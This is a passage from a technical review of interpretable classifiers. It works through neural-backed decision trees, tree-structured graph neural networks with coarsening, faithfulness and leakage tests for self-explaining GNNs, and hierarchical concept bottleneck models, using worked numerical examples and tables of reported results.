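| Tree: probability within the group | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Tree: product of the two | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The root's score for a group is the average of its logits, which follows from step 3. Vehicles average 2.5 and animals 2.0, so the root gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.62. Hard routing follows that branch and ends at car. Soft routing compares the four products and ends at cat, with 0.37 against 0.34 for car. The vehicle branch starts with more probability, but car and truck split it almost equally, while cat gets nearly all of the animal branch's probability. Wan and colleagues recommend soft routing for cases like this, where the root is wrong but uncertain and a later node is nearly certain.

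The path that accompanies the soft answer is odd when read as a sequence of choices, though, because the first choice goes to the less probable branch. The path runs from the root to "animal", at 38 percent, and then to "cat", at 98 percent.

The tree also disagrees with the ordinary last layer about the group. The ordinary probabilities of cat and dog add up to 0.69, but the root gives "animal" only 0.38. Both figures come from the same logits:

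$$\text{adding probabilities: } \frac{e^{4.0}+e^{0.0}}{e^{4.0}+e^{0.0}+e^{2.6}+e^{2.4}} \approx 0.69 \qquad\quad \text{averaging logits: } \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{2.5}} \approx 0.38$$

In the first calculation, one high logit is enough to make its whole group probable. In the second, dog's 0.0 counts for as much as cat's 4.0. The consequences are clearer if we change only the logit for dog:

| Logit for dog | Tree: animal | Tree: cat | Tree: car | Ordinary last layer: cat |
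|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.63 |

A very low logit for dog is appropriate for a picture of a cat. It hardly changes the ordinary last layer's prediction, but it makes the tree give "vehicle" a probability close to 1, so even soft routing predicts "car".

Adding fine-class probabilities also works well in practice. *Hierarchical classification at multiple operating points* (Valmadre, 2022) compared this method with classifiers that learn separate scores for coarse classes and work from the top down. Adding probabilities was more accurate at every level of specificity, both on 10,000 species and on ImageNet. Valmadre's explanation is that a coarse class can be very diverse, so separate fine classifiers capture it better than a single coarse one. An NBDT's root, which represents all animals by one averaged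 list of weights, could have the same problem.

The two methods do give the same result for the fine step, since dividing the ordinary probability of cat by that of animal also gives 0.98. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) computes its node-by-node probabilities from final class probabilities in this way.

### Training the network to suit the tree

Ordinary training does nothing to make averaged logits useful, since it only rewards a high probability for the correct class. Wan and colleagues therefore add a second term, the tree supervision loss:

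$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_t \big(-\log p_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{correct class})\big) + \omega_t \big(-\log p_{\text{tree}}(\text{correct class})\big)$$

The weight ω starts at zero, because the class weights are meaningless early in training, and grows steadily while β shrinks. The logarithm turns the tree's product into a sum with one term for each node on the path. Every training picture contributes a term for the root, but only pictures of animals contribute one for the animal node, so the coarse decisions count most in the loss. Hierarchical softmax, an alternative that averages a separate loss for each node, was about three points less accurate on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes.

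In the cat example, raising dog's logit from 0 to 2 increases the ordinary loss from 0.38 to 0.46 but reduces the tree's loss from 0.99 to 0.60. Training with the tree's loss thus encourages the network to give all animals fairly high logits when the picture shows any animal.

The effect on accuracy was large. These results are for ResNet18:

| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
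| Original network | 94.97% | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Tree without the extra loss, hard routing | 94.32% | 57.63% | 39.57% |
| Tree without the extra loss, soft routing | 94.38% | 61.93% | 45.51% |
| Tree with the extra loss, hard routing | 94.50% | 74.29% | 61.60% |
| Tree with the extra loss, soft routing | 94.82% | 77.09% | 63.77% |

The paper also gives 64.23 percent for the last figure. Without the extra loss, the tree only reinterprets the original network's last layer, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls from 75.92 to 61.93 percent. The tree and the network must therefore classify at least 13.99 percent of the test pictures differently. Anyone who clusters a finished network's weights and presents the tree as an explanation of that network should expect errors on this scale when there are many classes.

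With the extra loss, soft trees come close to the accuracy of ordinary networks or slightly exceed it. On WideResNet, a larger network, the soft tree scored 82.97 percent on CIFAR-100 against 82.09 for the original network, and 67.72 against 67.65 on TinyImageNet. Hard routing was still about three points less accurate on TinyImageNet, at 64.39 percent. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the tree reached 76.60 percent with an EfficientNet backbone, against 77.23 for the network itself.

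Wan and colleagues emphasise that the NBDT's ImageNet result is 15 points above the best earlier tree-based method, but that method reached its 61.29 percent with AlexNet, a much weaker backbone. With ResNet18, the NBDT reached 61.26 percent. Comparing each tree with its own original network is more informative, and the NBDT does well on that comparison.

Much of the accuracy gain seems to come from training with the extra loss rather than from classifying with the tree. When ResNet18 is trained with that loss but classifies with its ordinary last layer, it scores 76.96 percent on CIFAR-100 and 66.55 percent on TinyImageNet. Both scores are higher than the original network's, and the TinyImageNet score is also higher than the tree's. A developer who cares only about accuracy could therefore use the tree in training and classify without it.

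The choice of tree also affects accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a tree that followed WordNet reached 74.08 percent, three points less than the clustered tree, and an ordinary decision tree grown on the network's features reached 64.45 percent. But accuracy is weak evidence that the groups are meaningful. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026), which uses a related design, reached 91.00 percent on CIFAR-10 with a tree clustered from weights and 90.82 percent with a random tree.

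### Naming a node and testing the name

Clustering produces groups without names, so Wan and colleagues label each inner node with the most specific WordNet entry that covers all the classes below it. For one picture of a cat, their program prints "animal" at 99.47 percent, "chordate" at 99.20, "carnivore" at 99.42 and "cat" at 99.86. The calculation doesn't use the names, so changing them would leave the percentages the same.

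WordNet has no suitable entry for some groups, such as a pencil and a wire (both are cylinders) or a fish and a boat (both are in water). The CIFAR-100 tree contains groups like these, including one based on blue backgrounds. On ImageNet, only some nodes get a WordNet name, according to Wan and colleagues. A name also doesn't explain why an image took a particular branch. *Vehicle Behavior Prediction by Episodic-Memory Implanted NDT* (2024) makes this criticism and contrasts NBDTs with ProtoTree, in which every node has a prototype to display.

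Wan and colleagues treat a name as a hypothesis and test it in four steps:

1. Propose what the node separates, such as animals from vehicles. The proposal can come from WordNet or from a person who looks at the classes on each side.
2. Collect pictures of classes that were absent from training but fit the proposal. Elephants, for example, are animals that a network trained on CIFAR-10 has never had as a class.
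3. Send the pictures through the node and check which child gets the higher probability.
4. Count how often the child matches the proposal. If the share is low, try another proposal.

Unseen classes make this a real test. The node's training already ensures that cats and dogs go one way and trucks the other, so a high score on those classes would say nothing about animals in general. For nodes from a tree trained on CIFAR-10, with test pictures from TinyImageNet, the results were:

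| Proposed meaning | Unseen classes | Plain ResNet18 | NBDT node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% |

The plain network's coarse answer was the group containing its most probable class. This comparison is fair in the first row, because all ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals or vehicles. In the other rows, the node has only two options, while the network's top class could lie outside both groups. Those cases presumably counted as wrong, so part of the gap may come from the scoring. The second row also shows a weakness of the naming rule, because placental mammals are vertebrates and the two names therefore overlap.

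The nodes were better than the plain network at placing unfamiliar classes, but the improvement could come from the NBDT's extra training, its use of averaged scores instead of a single top class, or both. Running the retrained network's ordinary last layer on the same pictures would separate these causes. The nodes' accuracy of 74.79 percent is also not especially high for a choice between two groups. The root of a WideResNet tree did better on unseen CIFAR-100 classes, with scores of roughly 80 to 95 percent.

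Even a high score can't confirm that a node responds to animals and vehicles as such. In CIFAR-10, ships are on water and planes are in the sky, so a node could sort many pictures correctly by checking for blue backgrounds. Wan and colleagues found signs of this when they sent pictures of seashores through a tree. It put 88 percent of them in a group that they describe as vehicles with a blue context, mostly under "ship", although the pictures contained no vehicle. None of the tree's ten classes is right for a seashore, so this isn't an ordinary error, but it shows that water alone can be enough to send a picture to "vehicle". The tree sent 90 percent of teddy bears to "animal", and more of them ended at "dog" than at any other class, probably because of their colour and texture.

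The four-step test would miss the problem if the unseen vehicles also tended to have blue backgrounds. Pictures of ducks on open water and boats in car parks would reveal more, because the object and the background would then point to different branches. In step 4, someone who tries many proposals on the same pictures will eventually find one that fits by chance, so they should test the final proposal on new pictures.

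The groups in a tree can lack a sensible name. The tree built from a WideResNet with 97.62 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 separates all the animals from all the vehicles, while the tree built from a ResNet10 with 93.64 percent accuracy groups frogs, cats and airplanes together. Wan and colleagues conclude that more accurate networks give more interpretable trees. Two networks are weak evidence for such a general claim, and the neural collapse results suggest that it may not hold indefinitely.

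The strange group of frogs, cats and airplanes may accurately reflect the weaker network, if it gives those classes similar weights. A tree with more intuitive groups would then be more plausible but less accurate. The three classes may instead be only marginally closer to each other than to the rest, in which case the group means very little. The tree looks the same either way, so a developer would have to check the distances at which the classes merged.

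### Coarse scores calculated from fine ones

A path from "animal" to "cat" suggests that the program settled the coarse question and then used the result to narrow down the fine one. The way an NBDT calculates its scores doesn't support this reading. Multiplying the features by an averaged list of weights gives the same result as multiplying them by each class's weights and averaging afterwards. For a group of n classes with logits ŷ:

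$$x \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x \cdot w_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{y}_i$$

Wan and colleagues use this equation to simplify their program. It runs the network as usual to get the logits for all the classes, then averages logits to score the nodes. The program therefore scores cat, dog, car and truck before "animal", and calculates the coarse score from the fine ones. The printed path shows the coarse step first.

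A developer could instead store the averaged weights and use them to score "animal" and "vehicle" directly from the features. With hard routing, the program could then skip scoring the classes on the other branch. The answers and paths would be the same, so you couldn't tell from them which version was used. In both versions, the score for "animal" uses only evidence that is already in the logits for individual animals. HPnet differs because its coarse layer has its own prototypes.

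An NBDT's path is faithful to its own output, but not reliably to the output of the network that supplied its weights, given their disagreements on CIFAR-100. Retraining closes the accuracy gap but produces a different network, and two classifiers with equal accuracy can still give different answers. For one of their surveys, Wan and colleagues used only pictures that the tree and the original network classified differently, and each was right on 30 percent of them.

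Hard trees are faithful to the routing. In the example with four logits, forcing the root to choose "animal" changes the answer from car to cat, as the tree implies. The order in which the program calculated the scores does not affect this test, because the choice at the root still determines which classes remain.

Soft trees pass the test only in part. Forcing the root to "vehicle" changes the soft answer from cat to car, so the root affects the result. But as in Frosst and Hinton's trees, the answer also depends on nodes off the path. Suppose the logits for car and truck were 5.0 and 0.0 instead of 2.6 and 2.4. Their average would still be 2.5, so every probability on the path to "cat" would stay the same. But the answer would change to car, whose probability would rise to 0.62. Cat had won only because the logits for car and truck were so close, which its path does not show. The soft version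 of the NBDT is more accurate than the hard version, but its path explains less of the answer.

The equation does not support the strongest claim, that the path is faithful to the network's computation. The best counterargument is that the equation describes only the last layer, while the tree supervision loss trains the whole network. That loss favors features that separate animals from vehicles, and several results suggest that the backbone learns them. Averaged scores become accurate once the loss is added, and the nodes place unseen classes better than the plain network does.

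Wan and colleagues also searched ImageNet for the pictures whose features best matched the "animal" and "motor vehicle" nodes. In the network trained with the tree, these included sea creatures and trains, which CIFAR-10 lacks. In the ordinary ResNet18, the best matches were close to CIFAR-10's own classes, such as dogs, cars and boats. The coarse groups therefore probably reflect structure in the retrained features, more than just a way of adding up logits. It is less clear how much of this is due to the backbone, because the loss also adjusts the last layer. Repeating the training with the backbone frozen would give an estimate.

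The same last-layer features can separate animals from vehicles and cats from dogs, so both distinctions are available there at once. The NBDT would give the same path whether the backbone worked out the coarse group first, the class first, or both together. Telling these possibilities apart would require interchange interventions on the backbone's earlier layers, and a positive result would apply to the retrained network, not the original one.

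## Paths through a tree of coarsened graphs

*From GNNs to Trees* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies graphs, such as molecules and proteins, whose parts form larger parts at several scales. It builds a tree in which each step replaces the input graph with a simpler version, and the class appears only at the end. An NBDT instead keeps the input the same from the root to the leaf, and the levels of its tree are groups of classes.

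### Graph neural networks and coarsening

A graph consists of vertices and edges that join pairs of them. A molecule can be represented as a graph whose vertices are atoms and whose edges are chemical bonds. In D&D, a standard dataset of 1,178 proteins, the vertices are amino acids, and an edge joins any two that are less than 6 angstroms (0.6 nanometres) apart. The task is to decide whether each protein is an enzyme.

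A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a list of numbers for each vertex, such as a code for the type of atom. Each layer combines a vertex's numbers with those of its neighbours and multiplies the result by learned weights, a process called message passing. After three layers, an atom's numbers can depend on atoms up to three bonds away. An ordinary GNN then pools the numbers of all the vertices into one list and computes a logit for each class.

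Coarsening merges vertices into clusters, which become the vertices of a smaller graph. Chemists do something similar when they describe a molecule by its rings and side groups. In soft coarsening, a vertex can belong partly to several clusters. If the matrix S holds each vertex's share in each cluster, Z the vertices' numbers and A the edges, the coarser graph has these numbers and edges:

$$X' = S^\top Z, \qquad A' = S^\top A\,S$$

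Suppose that four atoms form a chain from 1 to 4, that each has a single number, and that there are two clusters:

| Atom | Number | Share in cluster A | Share in cluster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Cluster A gets 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.8, and cluster B gets 0.2 + 3 = 3.2. The edge between the clusters has a weight of 1.0. The bond between atoms 2 and 3 contributes 0.8, and the bond between atoms 1 and 2 contributes 0.2 because atom 2 belongs partly to B.

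### How the tree works

The Tree-like Interpretable Framework (TIF), as Yang and colleagues call their method, repeats this operation and adds branches:

1. Run one layer of message passing on the current graph.
2. Use a small network to compute the shares S.
3. Make several altered copies of S by adding a different learned matrix to each.
4. Coarsen the graph once with each copy. The resulting graphs are the children of the current node of the tree.
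5. Let a router, another small network, read all the children together and give each a probability.
6. Keep the most probable child, discard the others and repeat from step 1.
7. At the last level, compute the class probabilities from the one remaining graph.

A branch is therefore a slightly different way of grouping the same atoms. In the example, a learned matrix might move 0.3 of atom 2 from cluster A to cluster B. This would change cluster A's number from 2.8 to 2.5 and cluster B's from 3.2 to 3.5.

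TIF's tree runs from fine to coarse, with the full input graph at the root and the coarsest graphs at the leaves, whereas an NBDT runs from coarse groups of classes to single classes. In an NBDT, going from the root to "animal" rules out cars and trucks, at least under hard routing. A path in TIF doesn't rule out any classes, because any leaf can predict any class, so the explanation lies in the graphs along the path.

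Yang and colleagues illustrate this with MultipleCycle, a dataset they designed with structure at several levels. Each graph has an overall shape, either a ring or an open structure, and each point of that shape expands into a smaller ring or open structure, whose own points expand again. In one example, the overall shape is a ring of four parts. Three of the parts are rings and the fourth is open, so the correct class is "hybrid cycle". The router first chose the third of four coarse graphs, which showed the four parts in the right arrangement. It then chose the fourth of four coarser graphs, which showed the overall ring, and the network predicted the correct class.

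The two levels match the two facts that define the class, as they should in a level-by-level explanation. But all four candidates at the second step contained the ring, so the router's choice there can't have determined whether the network detected one. People also judged the match by comparing drawings with a known design, so it is evidence that the explanation is plausible.

The names of the levels are less reliable for real proteins. Yang and colleagues describe the levels of their PROTEINS explanations as functional groups (small sets of atoms within an amino acid), amino acids and whole proteins. PROTEINS comes from the same collection as D&D, but its graphs have about 39 vertices on average, compared with 284 amino acids per graph in D&D, so its vertices must usually represent something larger than an amino acid. Since coarsening only merges vertices, no level of the tree could show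 functional groups. The levels may still reflect the protein's shape, but they need different names.

### Two terms with the wrong sign

Training minimises a loss with several parts. Yang and colleagues use the same weights for all their datasets:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{link}} + 0.2\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{similar}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{diverse}}\big) + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}$$

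The first term penalises wrong classifications, and the second penalises coarsening that loses the graph's connections. For a single node of the tree, with branches i that have numbers Xᵢ and router probabilities pᵢ, the others are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{similar}} = \sum_i \lambda_i \lVert X_i - X\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{diverse}} = \mu \sum_{i \neq j} \lVert X_i - X_j\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

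The similarity term keeps every branch close to the unaltered coarsening X. The diversity term is meant to keep the branches different from each other, but with a positive μ, minimising it pulls them together, just as the similarity term does. In the four-atom example, the two branches have a squared distance of 0.18, and making them identical would reduce it to zero. A negative μ would solve the problem, but the paper gives no value for μ.

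The entropy term has the same fault. Its stated purpose is to encourage the router to explore several paths. Entropy is 1.39 for four equally probable branches and 0.17 for probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, so minimising it with a weight of +0.1 makes the router favour a single branch.

These may be printing errors that aren't in the code. The signs are the same in the preprint and the conference version. In the conference version, Yang and colleagues promise to release their code, and only the code can show which signs the experiments used. The signs matter for the explanation because a choice between nearly identical branches would hardly affect the prediction.

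It is also unclear from the equations how the router learns to choose well. Its probabilities appear in the loss only through the entropy term, and because the routing is hard, the classification error provides no gradient to the router. TIF's code may get around this by blending branches during training, as DecisioNet does. If it followed the printed equations exactly, the router would learn to make confident choices without learning which branch improves classification.

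### Accuracy

Yang and colleagues compared TIF with twelve other methods on five real and three synthetic datasets. The closest relative is GIP, which coarsens a graph to a single level and compares the result with learned prototype graphs. The table gives average classification accuracy over three runs, along with explanation accuracy, their main measure of the quality of an explanation:

| Dataset | TIF | GIP | Best of the other eleven | Explanation accuracy, TIF | Explanation accuracy, GIP |
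|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D&D (enzyme or not) | 84.19% | 79.32% | 81.56% | 89.11% | 83.47% |
| PROTEINS (enzyme or not) | 79.96% | 79.55% | 79.52% | 87.62% | 86.04% |
| ENZYMES (six types of enzyme) | 58.66% | 60.61% | 61.34% | 86.53% | 86.08% |
| MUTAG (does a molecule cause mutations?) | 94.44% | 91.21% | 94.35% | 88.21% | 90.05% |
| COLLAB (a researcher's field of physics) | 77.29% | 77.49% | 77.12% | 85.95% | 85.21% |
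| GraphCycle (synthetic) | 84.77% | 82.15% | 81.45% | 93.12% | 92.79% |
| GraphFive (synthetic) | 64.35% | 60.38% | 60.14% | 82.16% | 78.76% |
| MultipleCycle (synthetic) | 69.04% | 68.72% | 66.49% | 86.95% | 85.16% |

TIF was the most accurate method on six of the eight datasets, although some margins were tiny. MUTAG has only 188 molecules, so a lead of 0.09 points there is not meaningful. On D&D, TIF led GIP by almost five points, much more than the variation between runs of about one point. On ENZYMES, five of the twelve other methods were more accurate than TIF.

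Three of TIF's four largest gains over GIP came on the datasets with the largest graphs, which average about 280 to 380 vertices. Larger graphs have more room for structure at several scales, so this pattern is consistent with the argument for using several levels. MUTAG is the exception, with a gain of 3.2 points on molecules of about 18 atoms.

Yang and colleagues also tried two, four and eight branches per node. Four gave the best classification and explanation accuracy on D&D. They suggest that two branches offer too little choice and that eight add noise. Both kinds of accuracy fell when they replaced the router with a simpler linear one, and when they removed the altered copies, which also removed the branches. The branches therefore seem useful in training, but these averages don't show whether a particular protein needed the branch it took.

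### What the explanation metrics measure

TIF's four explanation metrics measure different things, and a network could do well on each without its path being the reason for its prediction:

| Metric | What it measures | How an unfaithful explanation could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation accuracy | How confidently another trained GNN classifies the explanation | The coarse graph contains clues to the class that TIF itself ignored |
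| Consistency | How closely the explanation resembles the known structure of synthetic graphs | The drawing is right, but the prediction depends on something else |
| Path consistency | How often the same input takes the same path when the test is repeated | The router always takes the first branch |
| Path importance | How evenly the network uses its paths | The router takes the branches in rotation |

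Explanation accuracy comes closest to testing sufficiency, meaning whether the explanation alone is enough for the prediction. But it relies on a second network, so it shows only that the coarse graph contains information about the class, not whether TIF used that information. In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that researchers often assess the fidelity of rule-based GNN explanations on internal concepts and overlook the pieces of the graph that a user finally sees.

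The two path metrics are even further from testing faithfulness. Suppose a router divided the number of vertices by four and used the remainder to pick a branch. The same graph would always take the same path, and a varied dataset would probably use the four branches about equally. The router would therefore score well on path consistency and on the usage part of path importance, even though its choices had nothing to do with enzymes. Path importance also draws on estimates of how much each path contributes, but Yang and colleagues report only how balanced the result is. TIF took more consistent paths on every dataset than their comparison model, a simplified binary tree with linear routers, but consistent paths can still be irrelevant to the classification.

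None of the four metrics tests whether the chosen path caused the prediction. A direct test would force the router to take each of the other branches and record how often the predicted class changes. If it almost never changed, a user could ignore the router's choices. Replacing the trained router with a random one would give a quick estimate of this effect across a whole dataset.

Even this test would be weaker than its equivalent for a class hierarchy. Forcing an NBDT's root from "animal" to "vehicle" should produce a vehicle, and the test fails if it doesn't. TIF's branches don't have meanings like these, so a changed answer would show that the branch matters, but not that it matters for the reason shown in the picture.

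### When the explanation is enough but says little

Most self-explaining GNNs have a simpler design, in which an extractor selects part of the graph and a classifier predicts from that part alone. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested several such networks and found limitations in both the networks and the faithfulness metrics. More recent papers explain how the selected part can be an unfaithful explanation even though the classifier receives nothing else.

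Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, proved that the usual training losses favour the smallest part of the graph that still gives the same prediction. The proof assumes a perfectly accurate network and an extractor that either keeps or drops each part. They also showed that such an explanation can have a faithfulness of zero on the simple task of deciding whether a graph has any edges.

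Their score combines sufficiency with necessity, meaning that the prediction depends on the explanation. Let s be the average rate at which the prediction changes when someone alters the rest of the graph, and n the rate when someone alters the explanation:

$$\text{Suf} = e^{-s}, \qquad \text{Nec} = 1 - e^{-n}, \qquad \text{Faith} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Suf} \cdot \text{Nec}}{\text{Suf} + \text{Nec}}$$

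If the graph has ten edges, the smallest explanation is any one of them. Altering the other nine never changes the answer, so s is 0 and sufficiency is 1. Deleting the chosen edge doesn't change the answer either, because nine remain, so n, necessity and the combined score are all 0.

This zero is less damaging than it sounds, because one edge is enough for a "yes" and the score is low only because the other edges would have been enough too, just as either ear identifies the cat. A more serious problem is that two different rules can have the same smallest explanations. Suppose a second rule gives "yes" only if every vertex has an edge. On every graph where the two rules agree, the smallest explanations are also the same, namely any single edge for "yes" and any single vertex for "no". A user could not tell from these explanations which rule the network had learned. If a graph has two connected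 vertices and one isolated vertex, the second rule gives "no" because of the isolated vertex, but any of the three vertices counts as a valid explanation.

Small explanations work well when the class depends on the presence of a pattern, such as a ring of atoms. The smallest sufficient part is then the pattern, and adding back the rest of the graph can't change the answer. For other tasks, Azzolin and colleagues propose a dual-channel network that combines a self-explaining GNN with a simple linear rule about the vertices' features. The network learned to use only the rule when it had to decide whether red or blue vertices were more common. It used both channels for a task in which the class depended on having both a ring and at least two red vertices.

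They checked this by setting each channel to zero. On the red and blue task, removing the GNN left accuracy at 99 to 100 percent, while removing the rule reduced it to 50 percent, no better than guessing. On the combined task, removing either channel reduced accuracy to between 50 and 60 percent. This kind of intervention shows which channel the prediction depends on, and TIF's evaluation of its paths does not include one.

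### Explanations that carry the answer in code

A classifier that sees only the explanation can still be accurate when the explanation is irrelevant. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show how with graphs of red and blue vertices. The class again depends on which colour is more common, but every graph also contains one green and one violet vertex. A self-explaining network can then work as follows:

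1. The extractor looks at the whole graph and counts the red and blue vertices.
2. If there are more blue ones, it selects the violet vertex as the explanation. Otherwise, it selects the green one.
3. The classifier translates violet into one class and green into the other.

This network always classifies correctly, and its classifier receives only the explanation. But the green and violet vertices are the same in every graph, so they can't be the reason for the answer. The extractor determines the class first and encodes it in the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues proved that several popular designs can reach the best possible training loss this way.

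They also trained networks to do this deliberately, then tested metrics on the resulting false explanations. On the coloured graphs, a metric that removes everything outside the explanation rejected 12 to 32 percent of them, while one that replaces everything outside it with material from another graph rejected at most 3 percent. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that such metrics are not interchangeable.

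The 2026 paper's remedy is the extension sufficiency test (EST), which keeps the explanation, adds back many different selections from the rest of the graph, and rejects the explanation if any of them changes the prediction. With 50 attempts per graph, it rejected 48 to 49 percent of the false explanations on the coloured graphs and 94 to 97 percent on a set of molecules. More attempts catch more false explanations. EST can reject a faithful explanation if a partial graph changes the prediction only because it is unusual, and it can't detect irrelevant parts in an explanation that also contains the real reason. An explanation that includes the whole graph always passes.

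Coded explanations can also arise without any manipulation. Azzolin and colleagues trained several networks normally on handwritten digits converted into graphs of small image regions, with settings that favoured small explanations. One network, SMGNN, reached 86.8 percent accuracy while highlighting the background, and EST rejected 99.5 percent of its explanations. Another, GSAT, reached 94.7 percent accuracy and mostly highlighted the digit, and EST rejected 2.4 percent of its explanations. The fault is therefore avoidable, but it can't be detected from accuracy alone.

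### Explanations that change when the network sees them again

Another check is to give the network its own explanation as a new input. If the selected part contains the real evidence, the network should select it again. Tai, Zhong and colleagues found that it often selects something else (*Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, 2026). On datasets where people had marked the important features, most of the changes affected unimportant features.

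Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, trace the changes in edge scores to message passing. The network scores an edge using the numbers it computes for the two vertices at its ends, and those numbers depend on the vertices' neighbours. Reducing the weight of some edges therefore changes the scores of nearby edges. They suggest that the network learns stable signals for the edges it needs, while the surroundings determine the scores of many others.

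Their remedy, self-denoising, lowers the scores of unstable edges. If an edge scores m₁ the first time and m₂ the second, its new score is:

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\, m_1\big)$$

With η set to 1, an edge whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.40 ends up with 0.45, and one whose score falls from 0.80 to 0.78 ends up with 0.78, so the more stable edge now ranks first. In all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets, the corrected scores agreed better with the human markings, by up to 3.9 points. The method added only 4 to 6 percent to the computing time. Results on a measure of faithfulness were mixed, so the clearest gain is in plausibility.

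Two alternatives require more computation. One is to continue training the network until its first and second explanations match, as in the paper on self-consistency. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) instead combine the explanations of several networks trained from different random starting points. With five networks, this takes about five times as much computation.

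However, stability can't rule out a coded explanation. Suppose the network with the coloured vertices selects the green one and then receives only that vertex as input. The graph now has no red or blue vertices, so blue is not more common, and the extractor selects green again. The explanation is perfectly stable even though it has nothing to do with the decision.

### What carries over to trees of graphs

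These experiments tested networks that select part of a graph, so their numbers don't apply to TIF. The same problem could still arise there, because TIF's coarsening and routing modules also process the whole graph before the final classifier predicts. A coarse graph has more room for a code than a selection of vertices does, because the classifier also receives a list of numbers for each cluster, which training can fill with anything that improves accuracy. The drawing shows the clusters and edges but not these numbers.

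The choice of path could also encode the class. Suppose that TIF's early layers determine whether a protein is an enzyme, and the router then sends enzymes to the first branch and other proteins to the second. If the two branches change the clusters' numbers in recognisably different ways, the final classifier needs only to detect which branch was used. Forcing an enzyme into the second branch would change the answer, so the path would pass the routing test. But the structure in the coarse graphs, which the user sees as the explanation, would have played no part in the final step.

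Sending an enzyme and a non-enzyme through both branches would distinguish these possibilities. If the predicted class depends on the branch regardless of the protein, the choice of branch is encoding the class. If the prediction depends on the protein instead, the coarse graph still carries the information needed for classification, and the choice of branch had little effect on these two inputs.

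A developer could also make the path consistency test more demanding by removing edges that don't affect the prediction, instead of repeating an identical graph, and checking whether the path stays the same. A router that relied on the number of vertices would still pass, so the developer should also add or remove vertices that don't affect the prediction.

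## Concepts arranged from general to specific

The coarse graphs in the previous section contained lists of numbers that people couldn't interpret. Concept-based models are designed to give each such number a name. They score a picture for properties such as "pointed ears" or "side doors" and classify it from those scores. Several papers from 2026 arrange the concepts in levels, using general concepts to support general labels and specific concepts to support specific labels. These explanations are easy to read, but a score can contain information beyond the concept it is named after.

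### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck is a layer with one score for each named concept. The classifier after it receives only these scores, and usually computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of them. A person can see which concepts raised the logit for "cat" and correct a wrong score by hand.

Early versions needed people to label the concepts in every training picture. Many newer ones use CLIP, a model that turns both pictures and texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. The score for "pointed ears" is then the similarity between the picture's list and the phrase's list.

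Leakage occurs when information about the answer passes through the concept scores without being part of what the concepts mean. The four-class network shows how this can happen. Suppose we put a bottleneck after its three features, with three irrelevant concepts whose scores happen to be:

$$\text{teapot} = f_1 + f_2, \qquad \text{glacier} = f_2 + f_3, \qquad \text{violin} = f_1 + f_3$$

The logit for dog was f₁ + 0.5f₂. We can get the same number from the concepts:

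$$\text{dog} = 0.75\,\text{teapot} - 0.25\,\text{glacier} + 0.25\,\text{violin}$$

For the cat photograph, the concept scores are 3, 1 and 2, and the logit for dog is still 2.5. The other three logits can be rewritten in the same way, because three independent scores are enough to recover three features. All the classifier's predictions would stay the same, but the explanations for them would be in terms of teapots.

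The version of CLIP that Wang and Paschke used in their main experiments represents each picture with 512 numbers, so about 512 unrelated concepts can capture all the information in those numbers. They tested this by using phrases of one to five random dictionary words as concepts. On ImageNet, a model with 1,000 random phrases reached 72.8 percent accuracy, compared with 73.1 and 72.9 percent for two models with meaningful concepts and 73.0 percent for a classifier that used CLIP's numbers directly.

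Easier tasks need fewer concepts. On CIFAR-10, 64 random phrases were enough to reach almost 90 percent accuracy. A concept bottleneck's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the meanings of its concepts matter.

### A small bottleneck at every node

Wang and Paschke's Concept Flow Model replaces the single, flat layer of concepts with a tree in which every inner node has its own small bottleneck. They build it as follows:

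1. Average CLIP's numbers over the training pictures of each class, and cluster these averages into a tree. Remove inner nodes whose groups are hard to tell apart, which keeps the tree shallow.
2. Ask a language model to name each group after looking at the classes in it.
3. Ask a language model for visual properties of each class. Discard phrases that contain a class name or nearly repeat another phrase.
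4. At each inner node, pool the properties of all the classes below it, and keep the few that best separate the classes.
5. Train the weights that turn concept scores into a choice of branch, leaving CLIP unchanged.

Let z be CLIP's numbers for a picture and C the matrix of concepts at node v, both scaled to standard length. The probability of going from v to its child j, and the score for class k, are:

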